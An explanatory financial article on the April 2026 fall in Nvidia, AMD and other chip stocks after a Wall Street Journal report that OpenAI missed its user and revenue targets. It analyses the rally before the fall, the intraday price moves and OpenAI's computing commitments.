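# The fall in Nvidia, AMD and other AI chip stocks after the Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI, April 2026

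## The chip rally, the record highs of 27 April and the report on OpenAI

Shares of chip companies fell on the US stock market on Tuesday 28 April 2026. The main index of chip companies lost 3.6%. Nvidia, whose processors run much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI), lost 1.6%, and its rival AMD lost about 3.4%. The night before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and a very large buyer of computing power, had missed its own targets for users and revenue. Investors and analysts disagreed about how the report and the fall were connected. Some took the fall as a warning that OpenAI might not be able to pay its bills, while others saw no threat to the demand for chips. Still others thought that prices had climbed so fast that any bad news would have made them fall.

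Chip stocks had risen for 18 trading days in a row. The run ended on Monday 27 April, hours before the Wall Street Journal published its article on OpenAI.

### The indices and how they count companies

A stock index combines the prices of many shares into one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 of the largest US companies, and the Nasdaq Composite covers nearly every share on the Nasdaq exchange, where many technology companies are listed. The older Dow Jones Industrial Average covers 30 large companies. A "record close" is the highest level at which an index has ever ended a trading day, though the index may have been higher at some point during a trading day.

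The usual gauge of chip stocks is the PHLX (Philadelphia) Semiconductor Index, or SOX, which tracks 30 US-listed companies that design or make semiconductors or the machines for making them. According to YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector*, the exchange set the index at 200 on 1 December 1993. Because investors cannot buy an index directly, they buy funds that copy one, such as the iShares Semiconductor ETF, or SOXX. Despite its similar name, SOXX copies a different index, the NYSE Semiconductor Index, so it moves closely with the SOX but does not match it exactly.

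The S&P 500, the Nasdaq Composite and the SOX all give a company more weight the larger its market value, meaning its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. (The Dow goes by share price alone.) One multiplication then gives the effect of a single company on the whole:

contribution = weight × return

Benzinga's *Michael Burry Just Did Another 'Big Short'* (2026) reports that AMD made up 7.24% of SOXX on 27 April and fell 3.52% that day. AMD's fall therefore took about 0.25 percentage points (7.24% × 3.52%) off the fund.

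Chip indexes and funds weight companies by quite different rules, and this alone can make two "chip" figures for the same day differ. Sumit (2026), in *Semiconductor ETFs Have Never Had a Run Like This*, explained that SOXX caps any one company at 8%, and companies outside the top five at 4%, though holdings can drift above the caps between adjustments. AMD, with a market value of around $500 billion, therefore counted for about as much in SOXX as Nvidia, with around $4.8 trillion. A larger competitor, the VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH), allows up to 20% for one company, and Nvidia has often been near that limit. A 4% rise in Nvidia adds about 0.28 percentage points to the return of a fund with 7% of its money in the company, and 0.8 points to that of a fund with 20%.

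### From the March low to 18 straight gains

The rally followed a fall in chip stocks in March, when the United States and Israel were at war with Iran and oil prices and bond yields had risen. On 31 March The Edge Singapore carried a Bloomberg report that chip stocks had fallen more than 13% that month and were on course for their worst month in three and a half years. Jim McCormick, a strategist at Citigroup, argued in the report that investors had been wrong to think technology was immune, because lasting high yields and energy costs would not help AI companies.

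The low had come the day before, on Monday 30 March. A version of the SOX that counts all its members equally fell 4.8% that day and rebounded 6.5% on Tuesday 31 March, calculated from daily values in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Net Total Return Index* (FRED). The ordinary SOX rose on all 18 trading days from 31 March to Friday 24 April. GMT8 Press' *Chip stocks are expected to create the longest consecutive rise record* (2026) noted during trading on 22 April that a sixteenth gain that day would be the longest run in data going back to 1994.

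A count of winning days is a slightly weak statistic, because one tiny loss resets it. SMH's holdings overlap heavily with those of SOXX, but its streak ended after 13 days when it slipped 0.04% on 20 April. The size of the rise is more meaningful. Sumit compared SOXX's run with its previous longest, 15 trading days in May and June 2014, when the fund gained about 8%. This time it rose 42% in 17 trading days, from $309.79 on 30 March to $441 on 23 April.

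Published figures for the rise in the SOX itself differ mostly because they start from different days. The *Stock Market Update* of 24 April 2026 from the market-news service Briefing.com put the index up 38.6% since the end of March, while Invezz's *Nvidia stock slides as OpenAI fears spark selloff in chip stocks* (2026) put it up nearly 50% from its late-March low. The first figure leaves out the big rebound of 31 March. If the ordinary SOX rose that day by about as much as its equal-weighted version, including the rebound raises the 38.6% to roughly 48%.

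Relief about the war explains part of the rise in prices. Washington and Tehran agreed a ceasefire in April, and *Intel's blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, put the S&P 500's gain by the 24th at nearly 13% in a little under a month. The relief was only partial, since oil tankers still could not get through the Strait of Hormuz and a barrel of Brent crude cost about $105. Chip stocks had also rebounded on 31 March, before the ceasefire, when investors had only possible peace talks to go on. And because a ceasefire helps nearly every company, it does not explain why the SOX rose about three times as much as the S&P 500.

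Chip stocks had rallied because of AI spending and the profits investors expected from it. Large technology companies were spending heavily on data centres, and chip companies were the first to book the sales. Chauhan and Agarwal, writing for Reuters on 24 April, cited forecasts that first-quarter profits in the semiconductor industry would be 109.2% higher than a year before, against 48.2% for the S&P 500's technology sector as a whole. Angelo Kourkafas of the brokerage Edward Jones told them there was "no sign that demand for AI is slowing down".

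Lower valuations also contributed to the rally. Earlier in the year, investors had sold technology shares because they were uneasy about how much the big companies were spending on AI and how little they had yet earned from it. The sector's forward price-to-earnings ratio (the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months) had fallen from a peak of about 31.8 in 2025 to around 22, so buyers in April could argue that they were paying less for the same growth. That argument was weaker for chip companies by the end of the rally, when the SOX traded at 26.6 times expected profits and the S&P 500 at 20.7.

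Intel published its results on Thursday 23 April, after SOXX had already gained its 42%, although accounts of the rally often give them as its cause. Intel forecast revenue of $13.8 billion to $14.8 billion for the June quarter, where analysts had expected about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel Shares Eclipse Dot-Com Peak After Blockbuster Forecast* (2026). On Friday, the last day of the run, its shares rose 23.6%, their best day since 1987, and passed a peak that had stood since 2000. The forecast mattered to other chipmakers because it pointed to strong demand for central processors, the general-purpose chips that work alongside Nvidia's more specialised ones when an AI model answers a query. AMD and Arm, which also have a stake in central processors, were up 13.7% and 12% during Friday's trading. The SOX finished the day 4.3% higher.

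Briefing.com listed AI enthusiasm and strong earnings among the factors pushing chip stocks up that Friday, along with "momentum" and "performance chasing", meaning that people were buying because prices had been going up and because they feared lagging behind those who already owned the shares. Nobody can say precisely how much of the 38.6% rise came from each factor, but the momentum part probably grew as the streak lengthened and made news.

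### Monday 27 April

The following Monday, the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,173.91 and the Nasdaq Composite at a record 24,887.10, while the Dow slipped to 49,167.79, according to the Associated Press (2026). The S&P 500 rose only 0.12% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.20%, and the Dow fell 0.13%. Trading was thin, and more shares fell than rose on the Nasdaq exchange, 2,499 against 2,189, according to Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq, close slightly higher in cautious start* (2026). Investors had reason to hold back because companies that made up about 44% of the S&P 500's market value were due to publish results that week, and the Federal Reserve was about to decide on interest rates.

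Chip stocks as a group opened sharply lower. The SOX was down 2.0% at 11:30 in the morning, according to an early edition of Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). It closed down 1.0%, ending its 18-day run, according to the *Stock Market Update* of 27 April 2026.

Benzinga reported a larger loss, 2%, for SOXX. Its figures appear to date from about 3:20 p.m. in New York, 40 minutes before trading ended, and the fund probably recovered a little by the close. Stock Analysis' *iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX)* gives Monday's closing price as $455.41. If SOXX had risen on Friday by the same 4.3% as the SOX, it would have started Monday at about $460 and also lost about 1% on the day. This estimate fits the recovery in the SOX. The fund still closed 47% above its low of 30 March.

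Several chip stocks fell further than AMD, which lost 3.5%. Benzinga's afternoon figures showed Marvell, a designer of data-centre chips, down 4.1%, and the equipment makers Applied Materials and Teradyne down 3.8% and 5.6%. Credo and Astera Labs, smaller companies that make parts for connecting chips inside data centres, had risen sharply during the rally and each lost more than 8%. The seven stocks that weighed most on SOXX together took about 1.5 percentage points off the fund.

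Nvidia, by contrast, rose 4.0% to $216.61, a record close that lifted its market value back above $5 trillion. The memory maker Micron gained 5.6%, and Intel added another 3.0%. Nvidia had lagged for much of the rally and, according to Invezz, had long traded between $165 and $195, so some of the money leaving smaller chip companies may have moved into the largest. Record highs were possible on a day when many chip stocks fell because the indexes give larger companies more weight. Nvidia was the most valuable company in the S&P 500, and its 4% gain, with help from Google's parent, Alphabet, outweighed many losses elsewhere. Only four of the index's 11 sectors rose.

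Several explanations for Monday's losses were circulating by the end of the day. After Friday's close, the investor Michael Burry had disclosed a bet against chip stocks. Barchart's *Nova, Analog Devices, and Qorvo Shares Are Falling* (2026) pointed to friction between the United States and China, which had just ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. For AMD specifically, Rallies' *AMD drops after Northland downgrade* (2026) reported that the brokerage Northland Capital had lowered its rating of the shares because it considered expectations for AI infrastructure in 2027 too high. Benzinga found no industry-wide news that would account for the drop, and some owners would have sold after 18 gains even without news.

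None of these explanations includes OpenAI's missed targets. But Northland's complaint shows that analysts who cover AMD had doubts about future AI spending before the Journal's article appeared.

The SOX's 18-session winning streak ended on Monday, 27 April. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* of 28 April 2026, written after Tuesday's close, said the index had snapped the streak "yesterday". Some later accounts got the sequence wrong, which makes the Journal's article look like the cause. *Global Tech Equity Pulse* (2026), an online market digest, described a 16-day streak in SOXX ending with the "OpenAI shock", getting both the length and the day wrong. The mistake is easy to make because Tuesday's fall in the SOX was more than three times as large as Monday's and came with a news story to explain it.

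### The April report

The Journal's article was headlined "OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO", an IPO being a company's first sale of shares to the public. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it reported that ChatGPT had not reached OpenAI's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It also reported that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets in 2026 after its rival Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI had also missed its revenue target for the year after Google's Gemini took some of its market share, according to Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*. Most importantly for chip stocks, chief financial officer Sarah Friar had reportedly told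 other company leaders she was worried that, if revenue did not grow fast enough, OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts, its agreements to buy chips or rent data-centre capacity over several years. Board members had also reportedly questioned chief executive Sam Altman's efforts to secure still more computing power. OpenAI dismissed the article as "prime clickbait". Gene Munster, an investor whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, told Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, that the article left unclear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary internal projections or more ambitious stretch targets, and by how much.

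The evidence places the Journal's article on Monday evening, after US exchanges had closed at 4 pm New York time, so it could not have moved Monday's prices. Climateer Investing's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the article's opening, carries the time "9:00 EDT" without specifying morning or evening, but only evening fits the other evidence. Roytburg placed the article on "Monday night" and SiliconANGLE (2026) on "late Monday". Bloomberg Law stamped its summary 3:15 am on Tuesday in universal time, which was 11:15 pm on Monday in New York. Neither Reuters nor Briefing.com mentioned OpenAI in their closing reports on Monday's trading, which would be odd if the article had appeared that morning. When regular trading resumed in New York at 9:30 am on Tuesday, the SOX was already 1.0% below its Friday close.

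## How far chip stocks fell on 28 April

The SOX closed 3.6% lower on Tuesday 28 April, after being down as much as 4.6% late in the morning. Published figures for the day vary a good deal, mostly because journalists wrote at different hours. A percentage in a market report compares the latest price with the previous day's close:

move = latest price ÷ previous close − 1

Nvidia closed at $216.61 on Monday. By 11:40 on Tuesday morning it had fallen 3.4% to $209.19, but it regained part of the loss and closed at $213.07, down 1.6% for the day.

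### From the first quotes to the close

Investors can trade US shares for several hours before the exchanges open at 9:30 am New York time, but few do, so a few orders can move a price a long way. At 7:53 am, *AI Trade Wobbles* (Farhath, 2026) reported that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips and networking equipment, were down between 3% and 6%. Another early report, from Quartz (2026), gave falls of about 3% for AMD and Broadcom and about 2% for Nvidia.

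AMD opened at $311.86, 6.8% below its previous close of $334.63, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Shares Gap Down*. Soon after the opening, Arm was down 8% and Intel 3%, Moadel (2026) reported in *Arm Holdings, AMD, Intel Crater in CPU Stock Shock*.

The table shows how the main chip stocks and the SOX moved during the day. All moves are measured from Monday's close, and all times are in New York time. A dash means the reports named in this section give no figure for that part of the day.

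| | Before the opening | Morning | Around midday | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3% to −6% | −2.1% (10:05) | −3.4% (11:40) | −1.6% |
| AMD | −3% to −6% | −4.8% (10:45) | −4.5% (11:20) | −3.4% |
| Broadcom | −3% to −6% | – | −5.2% (12:25) | −4.4% |
| Arm | – | −7.9% (opening) | – | about −8% |
| Intel | – | −3.3% (opening) | – | −0.6% |
| SOX | – | −3.0% (10:05) | −4.6% (11:40) | −3.6% |

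Most of the figures for Nvidia and the SOX come from three editions of Briefing.com's market summary: *Semiconductor weakness weighs on major averages* (2026) at 10:05, *Stocks pressured by rising oil prices, semiconductor weakness* (2026) at 11:40, and *Stocks slip as tech weaknes ahead of FOMC meeting, Mag 7 earnings* (2026) at the close. AMD's 11:20 figure is from Radiocor's *US midday shares mainly lower as AI issues dent tech sector*, and Broadcom's 12:25 figure is from *Sinking AI Stocks and Rising Oil Prices Weigh on Wall Street*, an Associated Press report in Biz New Orleans. Oninvest's *Concerns about slowing OpenAI growth interrupted a string of S&P 500* gives the closing moves of AMD, Broadcom and Intel.

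Prices fell at the opening and recovered unevenly. AMD had cut its loss to 2.9% by 10:25, according to Sharecast News' *US chip stocks slump on report OpenAI missed revenue targets* (2026), but 20 minutes later it was down 4.8%. The SOX kept falling after the first half hour. It was still down 4.5% at 1:10 pm, according to Briefing.com's *Semiconductor sell-off pressures market as oil rises* (2026), so most of its recovery came in the last three hours of trading. Nvidia began to recover a little earlier. By 1:41 pm it was down 2.4%, and AMD 3.2%, according to NDTV Profit.

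Some chip stocks recovered much more of their losses than others. Nvidia was down $7.42 a share at 11:40 and regained $3.88, slightly more than half. AMD recovered half of its opening loss and Intel more than four-fifths. Broadcom fell as low as $394.65 and closed at about $399.83, recovering only about a fifth of its loss, and Arm finished roughly where it had opened. The SOX also regained only about a fifth of its late-morning loss, so the description of a sell-off that faded by the close fits Nvidia much better than chip stocks in general.

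Some other chip companies closed down more than Nvidia. The equipment maker Applied Materials lost 5.9%, Micron 3.9% and the US-traded shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, 3.1%, according to 羅's Chinese-language market report *〈美股盤後〉傳OpenAI業績未達標「賣鏟股」巨震 費半摔超3.5%*. Qualcomm, which mainly sells chips for phones, lost only 0.2%.

All 30 members of the SOX fell, according to *U.S. Stock Market Review for April 28*, a post by an individual investor (南瓜美股, 2026). The day before, Nvidia, Micron and Intel had all risen while the index fell. The investor argued that the stocks that had risen most during the rally fell most on 28 April, and that Nvidia fell less because it had climbed more slowly. Nvidia and Arm fit this pattern, but Intel lost less than almost any other large chip company even though its shares had more than doubled since the start of the year.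 Intel had issued a strong forecast only five days earlier, which may have made its shareholders less willing to sell.

Investors traded 15.48 billion shares on US exchanges that day, about 15% below the average of the previous 20 days, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nasdaq, S&P 500 end lower on renewed AI growth worries*. Broadcom's volume was 2% below its average, even though the stock had one of the day's larger losses. Investors usually trade far more than normal when they panic, so these figures suggest that many owners of chip stocks did not trade.

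Later readers could easily think the fall was worse than it was, because many articles date from the hours when losses were largest. Moadel's headline used the word "crater" for three stocks within minutes of the opening. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia, AMD, and Other AI Chip Stocks Are Swooning. Blame OpenAI* (2026) appeared at about 2:30 pm, an hour and a half before the close. Biz New Orleans and Newsday (2026) carried versions of the Associated Press report from 12:25 and 1:34 pm. The first version gave Nvidia's loss as 2.9%, nearly twice its loss at the close.

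### The reported 11% fall in AMD

The largest error was SiliconANGLE's report that AMD fell 11%, in an article updated at 4:36 pm, after trading had ended. An 11% fall from Monday's close of $334.63 would have left AMD at about $298, but it closed at about $323. Even at the open, it was down only 6.8%.

AMD lost about 7.1% over Monday and Tuesday combined, so including Monday's loss does not explain the 11% figure either. The calculation uses the previous Friday's close of $347.81, based on the prices in Briefing.com's *Major averages little changed as tech momentum cools ahead of mega-cap earnings* (2026).

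The 11% figure for AMD is probably a dollar loss mistaken for a percentage, since AMD's 3.4% fall came to about $11.41 a share. SiliconANGLE also reported falls of more than 3% for Nvidia and more than 7% for Oracle, whose shares closed down $3.54 and about $7. The Nvidia and Oracle figures might instead date from the morning, when Nvidia was down 3.4% and Sharecast News reported Oracle down 7.7%. But AMD's largest reported loss at any time was 6.8%, so an earlier percentage cannot explain the 11%, while the dollar amounts fit all three companies.

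AMD closed down 3.41% according to the Chinese report and 3.4% according to Oninvest, but Parameter put the loss at about 3.72%. It is unclear why they differ by about a dollar a share, though Parameter may have used a price from after the close. The 3.4% figure is better because Parameter also wrote that AMD fell as much as 4.8% in the morning, which overlooks the lower price at the opening.

### The loss in dollars

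The percentage falls understate how much market value was lost, because a few chip companies are so large. The loss in market value is the fall per share times the number of shares.

One midday estimate had Nvidia and Broadcom together losing nearly $280 billion. Nvidia had about 24 billion shares. For Broadcom, MarketBeat (2026) gave a market value of $1.89 trillion at $399.83 a share, which works out at about 4.73 billion shares. (Google Finance's *Broadcom Inc* (2026) listed 4.76 billion in June, which would change the result by less than $1 billion.)

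| | Shares | Fall per share around midday | Loss | Fall per share at the close | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 billion | $7.42 | $178 billion | $3.54 | $85 billion |
| Broadcom | 4.73 billion | $21.75 | $103 billion | $18.37 | $87 billion |
| Together | | | $281 billion | | $172 billion |

The midday estimate was therefore about right when it was made, but by the close the loss had shrunk by almost 40%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Nvidia. Broadcom ended up losing slightly more market value than Nvidia, though it was worth well under half as much.

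Nvidia's rise of $8.34 on Monday had added about $200 billion to its market value. Tuesday's fall erased a little over 40% of that, and the stock still closed 2.3% higher than on Friday. AMD, with about 1.63 billion shares, lost roughly $19 billion in market value on Tuesday. If it had really fallen 11%, the loss would have been about $60 billion.

### Why the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%

The S&P 500 fell 0.49% to 7,138.80, the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.90% to 24,663.80, and the Dow fell 0.05% to 49,141.93. Nvidia and Broadcom pulled the market down more than any other companies, according to an Associated Press report published by KRMG, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/28/2026* (2026).

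Nvidia made up roughly 8% of the S&P 500 and Broadcom roughly 3%, so their contributions to the fall were:

Nvidia: 8% × −1.63% = −0.13 percentage points

Broadcom: 3% × −4.39% = −0.13 percentage points

These two companies thus accounted for more than half of the index's fall. Chip companies together made up roughly 15% of the S&P 500. If they had all fallen by 3.6%, the index would have dropped by about 0.54%, more than it actually did.

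The real effect of chip stocks was smaller, probably around 0.4 points, because Nvidia makes up about half of their weight in the S&P 500 and fell much less than the others. Nvidia counts for far less in the SOX, which limits the weight of its largest members. Nvidia's large weight also softened the fall in the VanEck fund SMH, though to a lesser degree. Oninvest reported that SMH lost nearly 3%, less than the SOX.

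Apple's 1.2% rise and Microsoft's 1.0% rise also helped the S&P 500. Each company makes up about 5% or 6% of the index, so together they added a little over 0.1 percentage points. The technology sector, about a third of the index, was down 2.3% at 11:40 and closed down 1.3%, the worst result of the 11 sectors. Some of that loss came from outside the chip industry. Corning, which makes glass and optical fibre, fell 8.9% after publishing its results.

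Energy companies gained 1.7% as oil prices rose. Makers of consumer staples (everyday goods such as food and drink) gained 1.0%, helped by a 3.9% rise in Coca-Cola after good results. The index still fell 0.5%, because the two sectors together made up less than a tenth of the S&P 500 and added only about 0.1 percentage points, roughly as much as Apple and Microsoft did. Losses of 0.9% in industrial companies and 1.1% in materials companies cancelled most of the two sectors' contribution.

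The Nasdaq Composite fell almost twice as far as the S&P 500 because technology companies make up more of it and energy companies make up very little. The Dow barely moved, partly because it weights companies by share price. The paint maker Sherwin-Williams lost $11.83 a share that day and Nvidia lost $3.54, so Sherwin-Williams took more than three times as many points off the Dow, even though Nvidia is a much larger company.

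Chip stocks fell furthest, but many other shares fell too, including some outside technology. On the New York Stock Exchange, 1.66 shares fell for every one that rose, and on the Nasdaq exchange, 1.76 fell for every one that rose. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, lost 1.2%, more than twice the S&P 500's small loss.

### Compared with earlier one-day falls

Tuesday's 3.6% fall was the SOX's largest one-day loss since 30 March, and the only other losing day between the two was Monday. The Nasdaq Composite also had its largest percentage loss in a month.

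But a month is a short time, and chip stocks often move this much. On 30 March, the equal-weighted version of the SOX fell 4.8%, based on FRED's daily values. The SOX itself had a considerably worse day in October 2025. GMT8 Press' *Chip stocks show a clear decline* (2026) described the index's fall of as much as 6% in June 2026 as its largest one-day drop since October 2025.

Chip stocks fell much further during an earlier scare about AI spending. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable AI model that it said was cheap to train, the SOX lost 9.2%. Nvidia fell 17% and lost nearly $600 billion of market value, about seven times the value it lost on 28 April 2026.

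The fall was also small compared with the rally before it. The SOX gained 4.3% on Friday 24 April, then lost about 4.6% over Monday and Tuesday, which left it roughly half a percent below its close on Thursday 23 April. If the index had risen about 48% from its low on 30 March to its peak on the 24th, it was still about 41% above that low at Tuesday's close.

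## Whether OpenAI's missed targets threatened chip sales

Nvidia and AMD together lost more than $100 billion of market value on 28 April, though neither reported losing an order that day. Some investors feared the Journal's report meant that OpenAI would buy fewer chips in later years. Other observers thought the sell-off was an overreaction, because OpenAI's largest orders had not yet begun to arrive and many other companies wanted chips.

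### How OpenAI's revenue turns into chip orders

Adam Crisafulli of the market-research firm Vital Knowledge said the news "raises questions about whether [OpenAI] can fulfill its massive infrastructure obligations", NDTV Profit reported.

Those obligations were large next to OpenAI's revenue. SiliconANGLE put the company's revenue in late March at an annual rate of $24 billion and its data-centre commitments at $600 billion. NDTV Profit described the $600 billion as the most OpenAI projected it would spend on computing by 2030. The difference matters because a company can cut projected spending without breaking a contract. If OpenAI spent the $600 billion evenly from 2026 to 2030, it would spend $120 billion a year, five times its annual rate of revenue in March.

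Roytburg wrote that the figure makes sense only if OpenAI's revenue roughly doubles every year. If OpenAI takes in $24 billion in 2026 and revenue then doubles each year, the total by the end of 2030 is $744 billion. If revenue grows by 50% a year instead, the total is only $317 billion, about half of what the computing would cost. A few missed monthly targets could therefore worry investors, because slower growth over several years would remove hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

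Until OpenAI's revenue catches up with its spending, investors have to pay the difference. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the company raised $110 billion in February, with $50 billion to come from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. But Tom's Hardware reported that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on conditions that the companies did not name. Slower growth would mean less money from customers and make investors less willing to cover the gap.

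OpenAI rents much of its computing power. About half of the $600 billion was part of a five-year agreement with Oracle, according to SiliconANGLE. A cloud company like Oracle builds the data centre and buys the chips, often with borrowed money, then collects rent from OpenAI. If lenders doubt that OpenAI will pay, they may refuse to finance the next building, so chip orders can fall long before OpenAI misses a payment. Something similar may already have happened at Abilene, Texas, the main site of the Oracle partnership. Two of its eight buildings were running in March, and OpenAI and Oracle had reportedly shelved an expansion after disagreeing about how to finance it.

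Nvidia had warned shareholders in its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026 that customers with less capital might struggle to finance large projects and might delay their purchases. It also estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed "a meaningful amount" of its $215.9 billion revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's cloud customers. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in the same words. Some of Nvidia's existing sales therefore probably depended on OpenAI paying its cloud bills.

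Share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years, so a threat to future orders can lower them before a company loses any sales. AMD's shares rose about 24% on 6 October 2025, the day it announced its agreement with OpenAI. This added about $64 billion to the company's previous value of $267 billion, according to RTÉ's figure for that value, although AMD would not start delivering the chips for at least nine months.

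### What OpenAI had agreed to buy

Chip companies measure these agreements by the electric power the finished data centres will draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. This figure doesn't show how much of the total the buyer has promised to take.

Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI had shrunk by April. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent, a statement of plans that usually binds neither side, for 10 GW of Nvidia systems and an investment by Nvidia of up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that by the start of February Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling reporters the $100 billion "was never a commitment". Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it was still finalising an agreement with OpenAI and could not be sure of completing one. On 27 February OpenAI announced a smaller deal, in which Nvidia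 would invest $30 billion and OpenAI would use 5 GW of Nvidia capacity, 3 GW for inference (running finished models) and 2 GW for training new ones.

AMD and OpenAI jointly announced a "definitive agreement" for 6 GW (OpenAI, 2025). But in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, AMD disclosed a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt of MI450 chips, with deployment due to begin in the second half of 2026. OpenAI could buy the chips itself or have another company buy them for its use.

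AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until October 2030. OpenAI earns the shares in blocks as it takes delivery of chips, starting with the first gigawatt and ending with the sixth. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600. At the closing price of $334.63 on 27 April, all 160 million shares would have been worth $53.5 billion and cost OpenAI $1.6 million.

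This gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep buying from AMD, and OpenAI could sell the shares it earns to help pay for chips. But bad news about OpenAI weakens this incentive by pushing AMD's share price further below the targets, which makes the remaining shares harder to earn just as OpenAI is looking for ways to save money.

Broadcom's agreement had the longest timetable. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design 10 GW of its own AI chips and develop and deploy them with Broadcom between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but for installing the racks of equipment they had signed only a term sheet, an outline that normally comes before a contract. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal, unlike those with Nvidia and AMD, included no investment or shares, so OpenAI had neither to lose if it slowed down.

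| | Headline total | Position in April 2026 | Money or shares for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 GW (letter of intent) | OpenAI to use 5 GW | $30 billion investment |
| AMD | 6 GW | Binding purchase of the first 1 GW | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | Chip supply agreements, but only a term sheet for the racks | None |

The headline totals add up to 26 GW. The companies had publicly described about 6 GW of that, less than a quarter, as firm (5 GW from Nvidia and 1 GW from AMD). Broadcom's supply agreements may also have included firm orders, but the companies gave no quantity.

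Gene Munster, the OpenAI investor, offered this looseness as a reason for calm, telling Roytburg that OpenAI's computing contracts depend on how fast it grows. This helps OpenAI's investors, because the company can shrink its bills if revenue disappoints. But if OpenAI can easily reduce its orders, chipmakers such as AMD and Broadcom, and their shareholders, have to bear more of the cost when it grows slowly.

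### The case for an overreaction

Chipmakers were growing quickly before most of OpenAI's orders had arrived. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, up 73% from a year earlier, and AMD's latest quarterly revenue was up 34%. AMD had not yet delivered any MI450 chips to OpenAI, and Broadcom had not installed its first racks, so their agreements with OpenAI had contributed little to either company's growth.

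The argument is weaker for Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI was already using in data centres run by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It also does not fully address the warning. Investors had paid 26.6 times expected profits for the companies in the SOX because they expected growth in 2027 and later, when OpenAI's orders were supposed to be large, not because of last quarter's sales.

A better argument that the missed targets did not threaten chip sales is that rivals still needed chips to serve the users and businesses OpenAI had lost. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to generative AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, which put it ahead of OpenAI. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Growth Miss Rattles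 AI Chip and Cloud Stocks* (2026) likewise argued that growth was spreading across more providers and that AI use was not shrinking.

ChatGPT was still growing. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million in late February 2026, which was less than 10% short of the billion it had wanted by the end of 2025.

But the new providers do not all use the same chips. Google runs Gemini largely on its own processors, which Broadcom helps design. Anthropic, in which Nvidia had invested, uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. AMD was more exposed, and AktienCheck's *AMD Aktie* (2026) judged that hardly any chip company had tied itself so closely to OpenAI. If people switch from ChatGPT to Gemini, total demand for chips may stay about the same while AMD loses sales. The argument is therefore more convincing for the SOX as a whole than for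 AMD.

Another argument that the fall was overdone is that an internal target is not a forecast. A listed company usually gives shareholders a forecast it expects to reach, and analysts build their estimates on it, but managers may set an internal target high on purpose to push their staff. OpenAI was a private company with no public forecast to cut, and it could miss such a target while still growing very fast. Munster called the reaction "an example of over-analyzing" and thought OpenAI's revenue was probably doubling every year, the pace at which it could afford the $600 billion. The argument is weaker if OpenAI used its internal targets to decide how much computing power to order, because missing them would then leave it with contracts too large for its income, however ambitious the targets had been.

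OpenAI dismissed the article as "prime clickbait" and told Bloomberg that the business was "firing on all cylinders". A spokesperson told reporters that the consumer business was improving and that demand from companies was strong. According to Channel Insider, Altman and Friar called the suggestion that they disagreed about computing power "ridiculous". OpenAI was mainly disputing that it was in trouble and that its leaders were quarrelling. None of these replies included a figure for users or revenue that would contradict the reported misses.

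The small reaction in the bond market gave the sceptics some support. Yields on Oracle-related bonds rose by only about 0.1 percentage points on 28 April, and newly issued CoreWeave bonds slipped a little, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI's 'Ghost Story' Hits Stocks Hard, but Bond Market Remains Unfazed* (2026). A rise of that size lowers the price of a typical ten-year bond by less than 1%, while Oracle's shares fell about 4%. Both companies depend heavily on OpenAI's rent, so their lenders would have had good reason to sell if they expected OpenAI to stop paying. Still, lenders need only to be repaid, and OpenAI could halve its future chip orders without Oracle defaulting. Such a cut could still hurt shareholders, because they are paying for growth.

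### What other large buyers planned to spend

On 29 April, the day after the fall, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft told investors how much they would spend in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived equipment. These four were the most likely to buy any chips that OpenAI no longer wanted.

| | Earlier plan for 2026 | Plan on 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion |
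| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion |
| Microsoft | No figure for the calendar year | $190 billion |
| Total | | $695–725 billion |

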